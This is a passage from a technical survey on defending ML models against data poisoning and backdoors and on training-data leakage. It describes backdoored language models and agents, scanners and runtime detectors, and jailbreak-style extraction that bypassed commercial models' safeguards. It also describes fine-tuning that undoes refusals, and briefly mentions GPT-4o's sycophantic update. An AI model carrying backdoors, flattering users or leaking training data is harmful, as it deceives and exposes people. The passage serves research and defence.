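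Neither taking the median nor capping is a good defense against backdoors. In the toy filter with a rare marker, clean messages never change the marker's weight, so the median change is zero and the filter does not learn the backdoor. But it also can't learn any genuine word that appears in fewer than half of the messages. Capping lets the filter learn rare words, but the attacker can offset the smaller steps by sending more messages. Tran and colleagues found that robust training methods from this literature did not reliably detect backdoored images.

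Stronger regularisation, which keeps a model's weights small, can even help an attacker. Koh and colleagues found that it makes the model less able to fit a few poisoned points. A weakly regularised model may be able to fit those points without changing much elsewhere, but a strongly regularised one has to shift its whole decision boundary.

### Training many models and letting them vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence with a guarantee that does not depend on what the poison looks like. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of $k$ groups, based only on that example's content. The defender trains a separate submodel on each group, and the submodels vote on every new input. An inserted example enters only one group, so it can change only one submodel's vote.

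Suppose 1,000 submodels classify a picture, and 700 vote for "cat", 200 for "dog" and the rest for other classes. The most damaging thing one inserted example can do is turn a vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which reduces the lead of 500 by two. After 250 insertions the result could be 450 to 450. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the class with the lower number. If that is "cat", the prediction survives 250 insertions, and if it is "dog", only 249. In general, the number of insertions or deletions that cannot change the winner $c$ is

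$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \ne c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$, and the term $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if the rival class has the lower number and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, and may affect two groups, so the same vote tolerates only 125 or 124 alterations.

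The guarantee extends to backdoors, but *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this holds only if the trigger does not already fool submodels trained on clean data.

The defender doesn't need to know anything about the attack, but pays in accuracy, because each submodel sees only a small part of the data:

| Dataset | Submodels | Accuracy without an attack | Insertions or deletions that half the test images tolerate |
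|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,200 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | Not applicable, as accuracy is below 50% |

Each of the 1,000 submodels for CIFAR-10 was trained on about 50 photographs and classified only 23% of test images correctly. The networks that Tran and colleagues trained on the whole dataset reached about 92% to 93%. A vote of 700 to 200, which is realistic for digits, would therefore be unusual for photographs.

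Accuracy is much higher if the attacker can change only labels, because each submodel can then learn from all the images while using only its own group's labels. With 1,000 submodels, this approach reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the predictions for half the test images withstood 392 changed labels. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who can add images.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a later version that gets stronger guarantees by training several submodels on each example. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, there may be little room for further improvement, because voting with the most data-efficient submodels is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

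Using 1,000 submodels is impractical for a large language model. Dividing the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model would leave each submodel 260 million. At 20 tokens per weight, that is enough for a model with 13 million weights, while the smallest model in those experiments had 600 million. Giving every submodel its own 260 billion tokens would take 260 trillion tokens of text and about 1,600 chip-years, at the 1.6 chip-years per model calculated earlier. The developer would then have to run 1,000 models for every reply. Because the models would rarely write the same reply, they would have to vote on each token separately, and each guarantee would cover only one token.

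### A guarantee against attackers who adapt

Voting protects a model trained once on a fixed dataset. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that keeps learning while an attacker watches and adjusts. It assumes that the model updates on one example at a time and each example is poisoned with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. The attacker knows the current weights and everything that has happened so far, and can choose any poison within a fixed limit, such as a maximum size.

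Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the harm done when the weights are $\theta$, and let $\theta'$ be the weights after the next update. For any function $\lambda$ of the weights, the long-run average harm is at most

$$B = \sup_{\theta,\, z}\ \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big] - \lambda(\theta) + \ell(\theta) \Big\}$$

where $z$ is the poison. When $\lambda$ is bounded, a short argument shows why. Each update satisfies the inequality, and when one adds up $T$ updates, all the $\lambda$ terms cancel except the first and last. Dividing by $T$ makes those two vanish, which leaves the average harm on one side and $B$ on the other.

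Suppose a model is estimating a number whose true value is 0, and moves a tenth of the way towards each new measurement, so that $\theta' = 0.9\theta + 0.1z$. Clean measurements are exactly 0. One in ten is poisoned and can be anything from −1 to 1. With $\ell = \theta^2$ and $\lambda = 8\theta^2$, the expression in braces becomes

$$-0.52\,\theta^2 + 0.144\,\theta z + 0.008\,z^2$$

The bound's largest value is about 0.018, at $z = 1$ and $\theta \approx 0.14$, so no attacker can push the average squared error above that, even by adapting to the model. An attacker who sends 1 every time achieves 0.0147, so the bound is close to the real worst case.

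Bose and colleagues applied the method to a *reward model*, which scores an assistant's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. They used HelpSteer, a public set of answers with human ratings, and calculated bounds for the helpfulness and correctness scores. The bounds and simulated attacks both showed that a poorly chosen learning rate and regularisation make the reward model vulnerable. Developers can therefore use the bounds to choose safer settings before an attack.

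The reward model in this experiment was a linear formula applied to 30 features derived from the output of an existing language model, BERT. This is much simpler than a reward model a company would use, and the researchers leave deep networks to future work. The defender also needs a good idea of the clean data, the poisoning rate and the limits on each poisoned example, and the guarantee does not hold if an attacker exceeds those limits. The guarantee limits the continuing damage but does not ensure recovery, so it is consistent with Hu and Duan's finding that regularisation cannot ensure recovery from a persistent attack.

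### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

Scanning looks for a backdoor in the model itself, so it can help someone who never saw the training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for models with public weights. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, which may include the poison. It then ranks fragments by how strongly they produce signs of a backdoor, such as unusual attention patterns. The user needs access to the model's files but does not have to know the trigger or retrain the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results for backdoors with a fixed output.

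Two other methods check a model's weights or outputs for backdoors. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the weight changes caused by fine-tuning with those in clean models. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) requires only query access to the model. It either feeds each answer back as the next prompt or repeats the same prompt, and checks whether the planted behaviour appears.

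| Method | Backdoors detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 models (87.8%) | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Changes in weights | 50 of 50 models | 2 of 6 clean models, or 0 of 6 after rescaling the scores |
| Feeding answers back | 2.16% of iterations | 2 of 1,185 iterations on clean models (0.17%) |
| Repeating one prompt | 0.83% of iterations | 0 of 1,200 iterations on clean models |

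The false positive rates are much less certain than the detection rates because the researchers tested so few clean models. Finding no false alarms in 13 models is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 21%, or about 39% for six models. The two false alarms in the weight comparison came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, so an unfamiliar training method can cause a false alarm. As with poisoned documents, if backdoors are rare, most alarms will be false even when the false positive rate is low.

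If all iterations were independent and equally likely to succeed, the per-iteration rates would mean that 100 rounds of feeding answers back expose a backdoor 89% of the time and raise a false alarm on a clean model 16% of the time. But the rates differ between models, and both false alarms came from Llama-3.2.

Some triggers are hard for a scanner to find because they are not fixed pieces of text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and a scanner called BAIT, which searches for suspicious outputs, missed the backdoored models but raised no false alarms on the clean ones. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites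 other cases in which the trigger was either a set of short strings spread across a conversation or the act of fine-tuning the model.

#### Watching for a backdoor while the model runs

An operator can also detect a backdoor when it activates. Some services speed up a large model by having a small one guess the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats an unusually low acceptance rate as a sign that a backdoor has changed the large model's answer. In its main experiments, the method missed at most 0.3% of queries with a trigger. Most false alarms came from short answers, where the acceptance rate can be low by chance.

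This check adds almost no overhead if the service already uses a small model, but that model must be clean. If both models learned the backdoor from the same data, both give the malicious answer and the check may miss it. A backdoor that activates only some of the time can also escape detection, because a query that does not activate it looks normal.

#### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

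Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests planting ten known passwords and training the model to ignore them, in the hope that it will also ignore the one an attacker planted. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) pursues a similar idea. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that another method, targeted latent adversarial training, made backdoor removal more effective without requiring knowledge of the trigger, but it stresses that neither detection nor removal can certify that a model is clean.

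### Tracing a behaviour to its source

If an operator catches the model misbehaving, the next step is to find the training examples responsible. The formula for how poison shifts the weights also works in reverse. Deleting example $i$ from $n$ training examples changes an output $f$ by about

$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

where $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on that example and $H$ is the Hessian of the training loss. In the toy spam filter with two poisoned messages at $x = 2$, the spammer's message at 0.4 scores −0.018 and gets through. The formula estimates that the score would change as follows if the operator deleted one training message:

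| Deleted message | Estimated change in score |
|---|---|
| A poisoned message | +0.089 |
| A genuine spam message | −0.020 |
| A genuine legitimate message | 0 |

The two poisoned messages rank highest. Deleting one and retraining raises the score by 0.098, enough to block the spammer's message again.

This is much harder with a language model. Its Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so the operator has to approximate it. If the poison consists of 250 similar documents, deleting any one may change almost nothing because the other 249 have the same effect. Tran and colleagues also note that influence calculations do not directly apply to backdoors, which cause no errors on ordinary inputs. The operator therefore needs to have seen the backdoor triggered.

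Tracing also requires the training data. Forethought recommends, in what it calls a rough research note, that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into a model, to filter the data and to help with audits after training. Such a record would be expensive for trillions of tokens and could itself contain private information.

### Returning to an earlier version

An operator who cannot find the cause of a fault can go back to a version of the model from before it appeared. OpenAI began rolling back GPT-4o within four days of the update that made it sycophantic. Rolling back works well for a sudden fault in a recent update, and the main drawback is losing whatever else the model has learned since the earlier version.

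A slow attack is harder to undo. In the earlier example of a spam filter whose error rate rises by 0.5 percentage points per release, reverting to the previous version after 20 releases undoes only 0.5 of the 10 points. If the poison entered through pretraining data, every later version built on that model may contain it. The operator also has to remove the poison from the stored data, along with any answers the poisoned model contributed, or the next round of training will bring the fault back. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

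### Restricting what an agent can do

Limits on an agent's actions can prevent harm even if nobody knows it has a backdoor. An operator could stop Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents from running the attacker's script by letting them connect only to approved addresses, or by requiring a person to approve any downloaded code before it runs.

To limit an agent's actions, the operator needs to know which ones the job requires, and stricter limits make the agent less useful. Limits also fail when the agent has permission to perform the harmful act. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) studies backdoored agents that leak data through their tools. If an agent's work includes reading customer records and sending emails, a list of permitted tools will not stop it from emailing a record to the wrong person. Such limits also do not prevent the agent from writing insecure code or recommending a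 particular brand.

### Whether defenders benefit from acting second

An attacker who posts poisoned data on the web has to finalize it before the developer trains the model. The developer can then inspect the data with methods that did not exist when the attacker wrote it, spend far more on computing, and test the finished model before anyone uses it. Forethought calls this a *last-mover advantage*. It is greatest when the poisoned data is on old web pages and smallest when attackers know which tests the developer will run.

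Koh and colleagues' results are the best argument against relying on the defender's advantage of acting after the attacker. Their defender used methods the attacker already knew, so the attacker could work out in advance which poisoned data would get through. Forethought therefore suggests that companies keep some details of their filters and audits secret. This makes it harder for attackers to practise, but outsiders also have more trouble checking that the defences work.

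Defenders of language models also have trouble finding the attacks they should prepare for. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that developers could search automatically for the worst attack on an image classifier but cannot do so for a language model, because they cannot define a harmful answer precisely enough. They add that the original tests of some defences overestimated how robust those defences were. Even a developer who acts after the attacker may have tested a defence only against weak attacks.

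Continual retraining reduces the developer's advantage because an attacker can study each release and change the poison before the next one. The developer can still choose when to train, hold back new data for checking, and reject suspicious updates. These options are most useful when the developer keeps its old data and models, since it can then act on poison that it discovers only years later.

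## How private training data leaks from a model

Training data can harm people even if nobody has poisoned it, because a model may reveal private details from it. People use "leak" for several different things, and evidence of one may be only weak evidence of the others.

*Memorisation* is a model's retention of information specific to particular training examples. This information is stored in the model's weights and may never appear in its output. *Extraction* is recovering memorised data by querying the model or examining its weights. In *membership inference*, an attacker who already has a record tries to determine whether it was in the training data.

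*Attribute inference* means working out a personal fact, such as someone's age or address, from other information. Researchers use the term for two attacks. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) defines it as an attack in which someone who has part of a record uses the model to guess the rest. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, a position paper by Mireshghallah and Li (2025), describes a model guessing a person's location from a seemingly anonymous photo. The second attack relies on general knowledge, so it works even on people who aren't in the training data.

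### A quotation, a phone number and a medical record

The hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" appears all over the web, so a model's reciting it reveals no private information. It also doesn't show that any particular page was in the training data, because the model could have learned the line from many other pages.

A model can memorise a phone number that appeared once in its training data, yet the number can still be hard to extract. A model that had learned only that phone numbers have ten digits would produce any given number with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. If training raises this to 1 in 10 million, the model has memorised something, since the number is now a thousand times as likely. But a stranger would need about 7 million attempts for an even chance of seeing it, and could not tell it from the wrong numbers.

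Suppose a hospital trains a model on records from its HIV clinic, and an employer already knows a good deal about one patient's medical history. If the employer finds out that the patient's record was in the training data, the employer learns the diagnosis, even if the model never outputs any of the record.

Liu, Evans and Xiong proved that protecting a model against either membership inference or extraction does not guarantee protection against the other, as the quotation and the phone number illustrate. Membership inference depends on how much a record's presence in the training data raised its probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability ends up. The model is likely to produce the quotation with or without any one page, but unlikely to produce the phone number even after a thousandfold increase in its probability. A developer therefore cannot show that a model won't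 recite its training data just by showing that membership inference fails.

### Why models memorise

Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the tokens in its data. The model can do this for most tokens by learning general patterns such as grammar. But no pattern predicts the digits of a phone number, so the model can raise their probability only by memorising them. Rare material may also stay memorised for longer because fewer other examples change the same weights. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models memorised more of a language's text when the training data contained less of it, at least within groups of similar languages.

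Repetition is easier to measure. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer had published the training data and its exact order. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. They then compared the resulting model with the official one, which had been trained on the same data apart from the insertions.

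Inserting a previously unseen document once raised the average log-probability of its tokens by 0.022, which makes each token about 2% more likely. For scientific papers, the effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.0232 for one copy to 0.7258 for 32. These figures look small, but the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the average applied to every token in a 50-token passage, one copy would multiply the passage's probability by

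$$e^{50 \times 0.0232} \approx 3$$

and 32 copies by

$$e^{50 \times 0.7258} \approx 6 \times 10^{15}$$

A few dozen repetitions can therefore turn a faint trace into text that a stranger can extract, and removing duplicates helps to protect privacy.

An inserted document's effect on the model fades as training continues. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of training. Those inserted after update 20,000 kept 82%, but their peak was much lower because the learning rate had fallen. The official post-training procedure left 89% of the average remaining effect intact.

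Larger models have more capacity to store details, and Luo and colleagues cite work in which extraction rose consistently with model size. By contrast, *Hubble* (2025) showed that training on a larger dataset reduces memorisation of inserted test passages. It compared models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with and without those passages.

### Measuring extraction

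*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for extraction. Testers take 100 tokens of known training text and give the model the first 50. The passage counts as extracted if the model produces the other 50 exactly. Testers often use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so they need only one attempt per passage.

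Chat assistants usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, and an attacker can ask again. The chance $p$ of producing the whole passage in one attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose a model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 87%. Then $p = 0.87^{50} \approx 0.001$, and in 1,000 attempts the chance of success is

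$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

The attacker would need about 3,000 attempts to raise it to 95%.

Greedy decoding would reproduce this passage on the first attempt, because every correct token is the most likely one. But it can miss passages that are easy to extract by sampling. Suppose that in a 50-token passage, 49 of the correct tokens each have a probability of 99%, but the remaining one has a probability of 30% and a wrong token in its place has 60%. Greedy decoding never produces the passage, while random sampling produces it in 18% of attempts.

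A tester also has to check that the output is real, because a model asked for an email address will nearly always write something that looks like one. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, an empty email header 5,000 times. On average, the replies contained 374 distinct addresses that the researchers found in the Enron emails, a public archive that was part of the model's training data.

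Another test is to plant a *canary*, a random string, in the data before training. A random string is not predictable from other text, so a model that produces it must have memorised it. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) proposes applying both kinds of test to models trained on patient records. The tester would give the model the earlier part of a patient's history as the prefix and see whether it continues with that patient's real diagnoses.

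### Why a match does not prove memorisation

A model can produce real text that it has not memorised. In the extreme case, the prompt contains a sentence and asks the model to repeat it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) showed that a more serious test for memorisation also gives false positives. The test searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a given sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. By this test, Llama 2 13B had memorised a Wayne Gretzky quote, but also a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data ended.

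Their remedy is to run the same test on comparable text that cannot have been in the training data. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after that data ended. When the model had to continue a passage for ten tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. It also reproduced 1.84% of the unseen passages. Those matches were false positives, so a researcher who tested only training data would have greatly overstated memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match, which turned out to be text the model had seen.

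Cooper and colleagues also replaced the yes-or-no result with a threshold. They scored each passage by its probability and set the threshold at the fifth-highest score among the 5,000 unseen passages, which allows one false positive in 1,000. Long continuations are harder to reproduce but gave better evidence of memorisation. After subtracting the expected false positives, the researchers could show that the model had memorised 2.64% of the 50-token continuations but only 1.06% of the ten-token ones.

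#### Memorised text that nobody could extract

The same comparison works for a single book. Cooper and colleagues paired books that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on with newer books by the same authors. For *The Hunger Games*, they used *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after removing its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe. They took the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token passage in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

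These thresholds were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but practically none of *Killer Instinct*. The threshold depends on the choice of comparison book, and a book by the same author is an imperfect comparison. But the first two results hold by a wide margin. Even with a threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still exceeded it.

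Most of this text is impractical to extract. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ attempts to extract with 95% confidence. At 1,000 attempts a second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts, an attacker could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if small differences are allowed. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling text *extractably memorised* only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and someone could realistically get the model to produce it.

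### Membership inference and its error rates

A membership test gives each record a score and classifies it as a member of the training data if the score is above a threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of members that the test identifies, and the *false positive rate* is the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers summarise the trade-off with the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

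The simplest score is the model's loss on a record, which tends to be lower if the model trained on it. But familiar text, such as a nursery rhyme, has a low loss either way. Stronger attacks correct for this by comparing the model with *reference models* trained without the record.

#### Why early results looked better

Several early membership inference attacks on language models reported an AUC of about 0.8 on tests that used the model's training cutoff date to separate members (text the model had trained on) from non-members. One such test, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia material from before 2017 as members and material from after 2023 as non-members. An attack could succeed by detecting that a page was recent, whether or not the model had trained on it. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that simple methods could tell the two groups apart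 without using the model.

Later tests matched the groups more carefully. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested Pythia, a family of open models, late in training, comparing random samples of the data it had already trained on with random samples of the data still to come. Classifiers given only the text scored close to 0.5, as they should when the groups match, and existing attacks had limited success. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. The best of 18 attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. Without the matching, the AUC of individual attacks moved by up to 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down.

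In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether membership inference attacks were failing because they lacked enough reference models. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, which few attackers could do. The attacks' AUC still stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions, and larger models were not consistently easier to attack. Training a small model for two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

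| Test | AUC | Members found at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Banaei and colleagues, no reference model | 0.57 at best | At most 1.6% |
| Banaei and colleagues, a reference trained on the same data mixture in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| Banaei and colleagues, the same model without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Hayes and colleagues, 128 reference models | 0.55 to 0.70 | Not given here |
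| Shi and colleagues, best of 18 attacks | 0.68 | Not given here |

#### What a positive result means

The test with an AUC of 0.767 identifies very few training documents. Suppose an auditor uses it to screen 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test finds about 8 of the 200 and wrongly flags about 998 others, so fewer than 1% of the flagged documents were in the training data. A real attacker would do worse, because nobody outside the experiment has an identical model that lacks only the documents in question.

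Near-duplicates make it unclear what counts as being in the training data. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a text that was never in the data may overlap heavily with one that was. A lightly edited copy of a training document may also reveal the same secret without matching the original.

Some material is much easier to detect. Shi and colleagues found that the more effective attacks reached an average AUC of 0.88 on a curated set of school maths problems. Using a separate threshold for each type of document, Banaei and colleagues identified 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition also makes detection easier. The true positive rate was 79% for papers inserted eight times, although they had few papers to measure it on.

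The medical record is a case where membership inference can do real harm, because hospitals are more likely to fine-tune a model on a small dataset than to pretrain one on the web. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.826 across six datasets, and a true positive rate of 19.8% at a 1% false positive rate on one of them. An employer who already suspects a particular person also starts with better odds than an auditor who screens thousands of documents. If the employer thinks there is a 50% chance that the person attended the clinic, a positive result from such a test raises it to

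$$\frac{0.198}{0.198 + 0.01} \approx 95\%$$

A negative result hardly clears anyone, since the test misses four members out of five.

#### Many documents at once

A publisher who wants to know whether a company trained on its archive can combine weak evidence from many documents. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting the inserted documents, with a 5% false positive rate. The publisher would need a close reference model and similar documents known to be absent from the training data. Without them the result can mislead, because training on many scientific papers also raises the probability a model assigns to other scientific papers. This effect added 0.042 per token for papers that had not been inserted, more than the 0.023 that an inserted paper gained from its own presence.

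*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) raises the broader objection that outsiders usually cannot measure an attack's false positive rate on a commercial model, because they cannot obtain a fair sample of documents that could have been in the training data but were not.

### Extraction from production models

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT with what is now called a *divergence attack*. According to Ahmed and colleagues, simple, repetitive prompts got past the safeguards of early versions and made the model output training text word for word. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) studied why this happens. They gave 500 repetitive prompts to Llama 2 70B, which abandoned the task 78% of the time, usually without reproducing memorised text. When it did reproduce such text, it had first become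 highly uncertain about the next token for a sustained stretch.

Deliberately causing this uncertainty produced an extraction rate of up to 22.2% on Llama 2 70B. The researchers confirmed matches by searching public datasets for runs of 50 tokens. A match of that length is unlikely to be chance, but it does not show that the text was private. One of the extracted examples was the psalm "The Lord is my shepherd".

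Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked for the continuation, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had bypassed their safeguards. These are the shares of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that they recovered in long, nearly exact passages:

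| Model | Share of the book |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank the models by risk. The researchers mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised, and most of their experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. The procedure still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, 90 days after the researchers had told the companies about it.

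#### Fine-tuning can bring memorised text back

Post-training can teach a model to refuse to recite a book without removing the book from its weights. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. They then gave the models summaries of other books, but none of their text, and the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some of the books. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect.

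The highest percentages need some caution because they count every run of at least five matching words across 100 attempts per passage, and short runs are weak evidence of memorisation. In the tests on other authors, runs of five to nine words made up 76.6% of the total. However, the researchers also compared unrelated books and found that chance matches were far less common than their results. Longer runs are stronger evidence, and GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words.

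The clearest sign that post-training hides memorised text came from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta released versions from before and after post-training. The earlier version readily reproduced books. Post-training mostly stopped this, but fine-tuning on Murakami's writing restored most of the ability. An attacker can do the same to a commercial model if the company sells fine-tuning as a service.

### Repeated personal details in fine-tuning data

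Books are famous and appear many times on the web, so they are a poor guide to how often a model reveals a private person's details. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, placed 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between one and 50 times. They then gave the model the text that preceded each one and checked whether it produced the address or number.

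The models almost never revealed details that appeared only once in the training data, even though training went through the data three times. Extraction rose sharply with repetition, but the number of repetitions this took differed by model. Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16.4% of the details that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times, and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 2 2B reached 88.1% at ten repetitions. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost nothing at ten repetitions but 61.7% at 50, and VaultGemma 1B revealed 45.8% at 50.

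Different details appeared at each frequency, so some groups could have been easier to memorise than others. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues retrained Gemma 2 2B with the same 50 details at every frequency. The extraction rate rose from zero at one repetition to 36% at five and 90% at ten.

A company therefore cannot assume that a number of repetitions that is safe for one model is safe for another. The test also favoured the attacker, because the fine-tuning taught the models to output personal details and the attacker knew the surrounding text. Training with differential privacy prevented every extraction in this experiment, though it made the models less accurate.

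Membership scores did little to predict which details the models would reveal. Across the tests without differential privacy, a leading membership attack had an AUC of only 0.544 at separating the details that the models revealed from those they did not. Hayes and colleagues likewise found no correlation between membership attacks and extraction attacks in pretrained models. A company that wants to know whether its model will reveal customers' phone numbers therefore has to try to extract them.

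### Filling in the gaps in a redacted document

Most language models generate text from left to right. A *diffusion language model* starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the text on both sides. Luo and colleagues gave both kinds of model only the text before a personal detail and found that diffusion models leaked substantially less personal information.

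That test didn't ask diffusion models to fill gaps in text, which is what they do best. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two diffusion models on 10,000 Enron emails and hid only the personal details. This raised the share of details recovered by a factor of 2.5 to 4.5 compared with giving the models only the preceding text. One of the diffusion models, LLaDA-8B, recovered 40.5% of email addresses, against 35.9% for a conventional model of similar size that saw only the preceding text. The conventional model's results improved when the attacker used the text after the gap to rank its guesses.

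If a model has trained on the original of a redacted document, such as a court filing with the names and addresses blacked out, an attacker could use the model to recover the missing text. The published version would be an almost perfect prompt. Wang and Asokan also showed that an attacker could recover some users' prompts from the model's known responses by asking the model to fill in the text that came before them.

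### Privacy risks that do not involve memorisation

Mireshghallah and Li argue that research on memorisation has drawn attention away from larger privacy risks. They examined 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92% dealt either with memorisation or with cryptographic protection of users' conversations. Less than 8% covered assistants that leak a user's documents while carrying out a task, models that infer personal attributes, or models that collect scattered public facts about someone. In one example, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of a person's cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Websites often ask for a pet's name when someone forgets a password.

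Chat logs can expose private data whether or not a model has memorised it. Someone who obtains a log can read the whole conversation and doesn't have to guess whether the model made it up. Mireshghallah and Li cite reports that public links had exposed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, and that more than 225,000 sets of OpenAI login details had appeared on criminal marketplaces. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve users' conversations, including ones they had deleted.

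The number of papers on a subject does not measure the harm it causes, and there is no common scale for comparing exposed conversations with extracted phone numbers. Still, the argument is persuasive for ordinary users, because the best attacks on pretraining data mostly recover text that is already public, whereas people tell chatbots things they have told nobody else.

The two risks are also linked, because a company that wants to train on conversations has a reason to store them longer. When Anthropic began using consumers' chats for training in 2025, it extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who did not opt out. A thief or a court could then obtain years of conversations, even if the model trained on them had memorised none of them.

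## Reducing privacy leakage

A conversation that a company never stores cannot leak from its logs or from a model trained on them. If the company does store conversations, it can remove names and duplicates, train the model in a way that limits what it retains, filter its answers, or try to delete a record afterwards. Each of these measures prevents only some leaks.

### Collecting less and asking for consent

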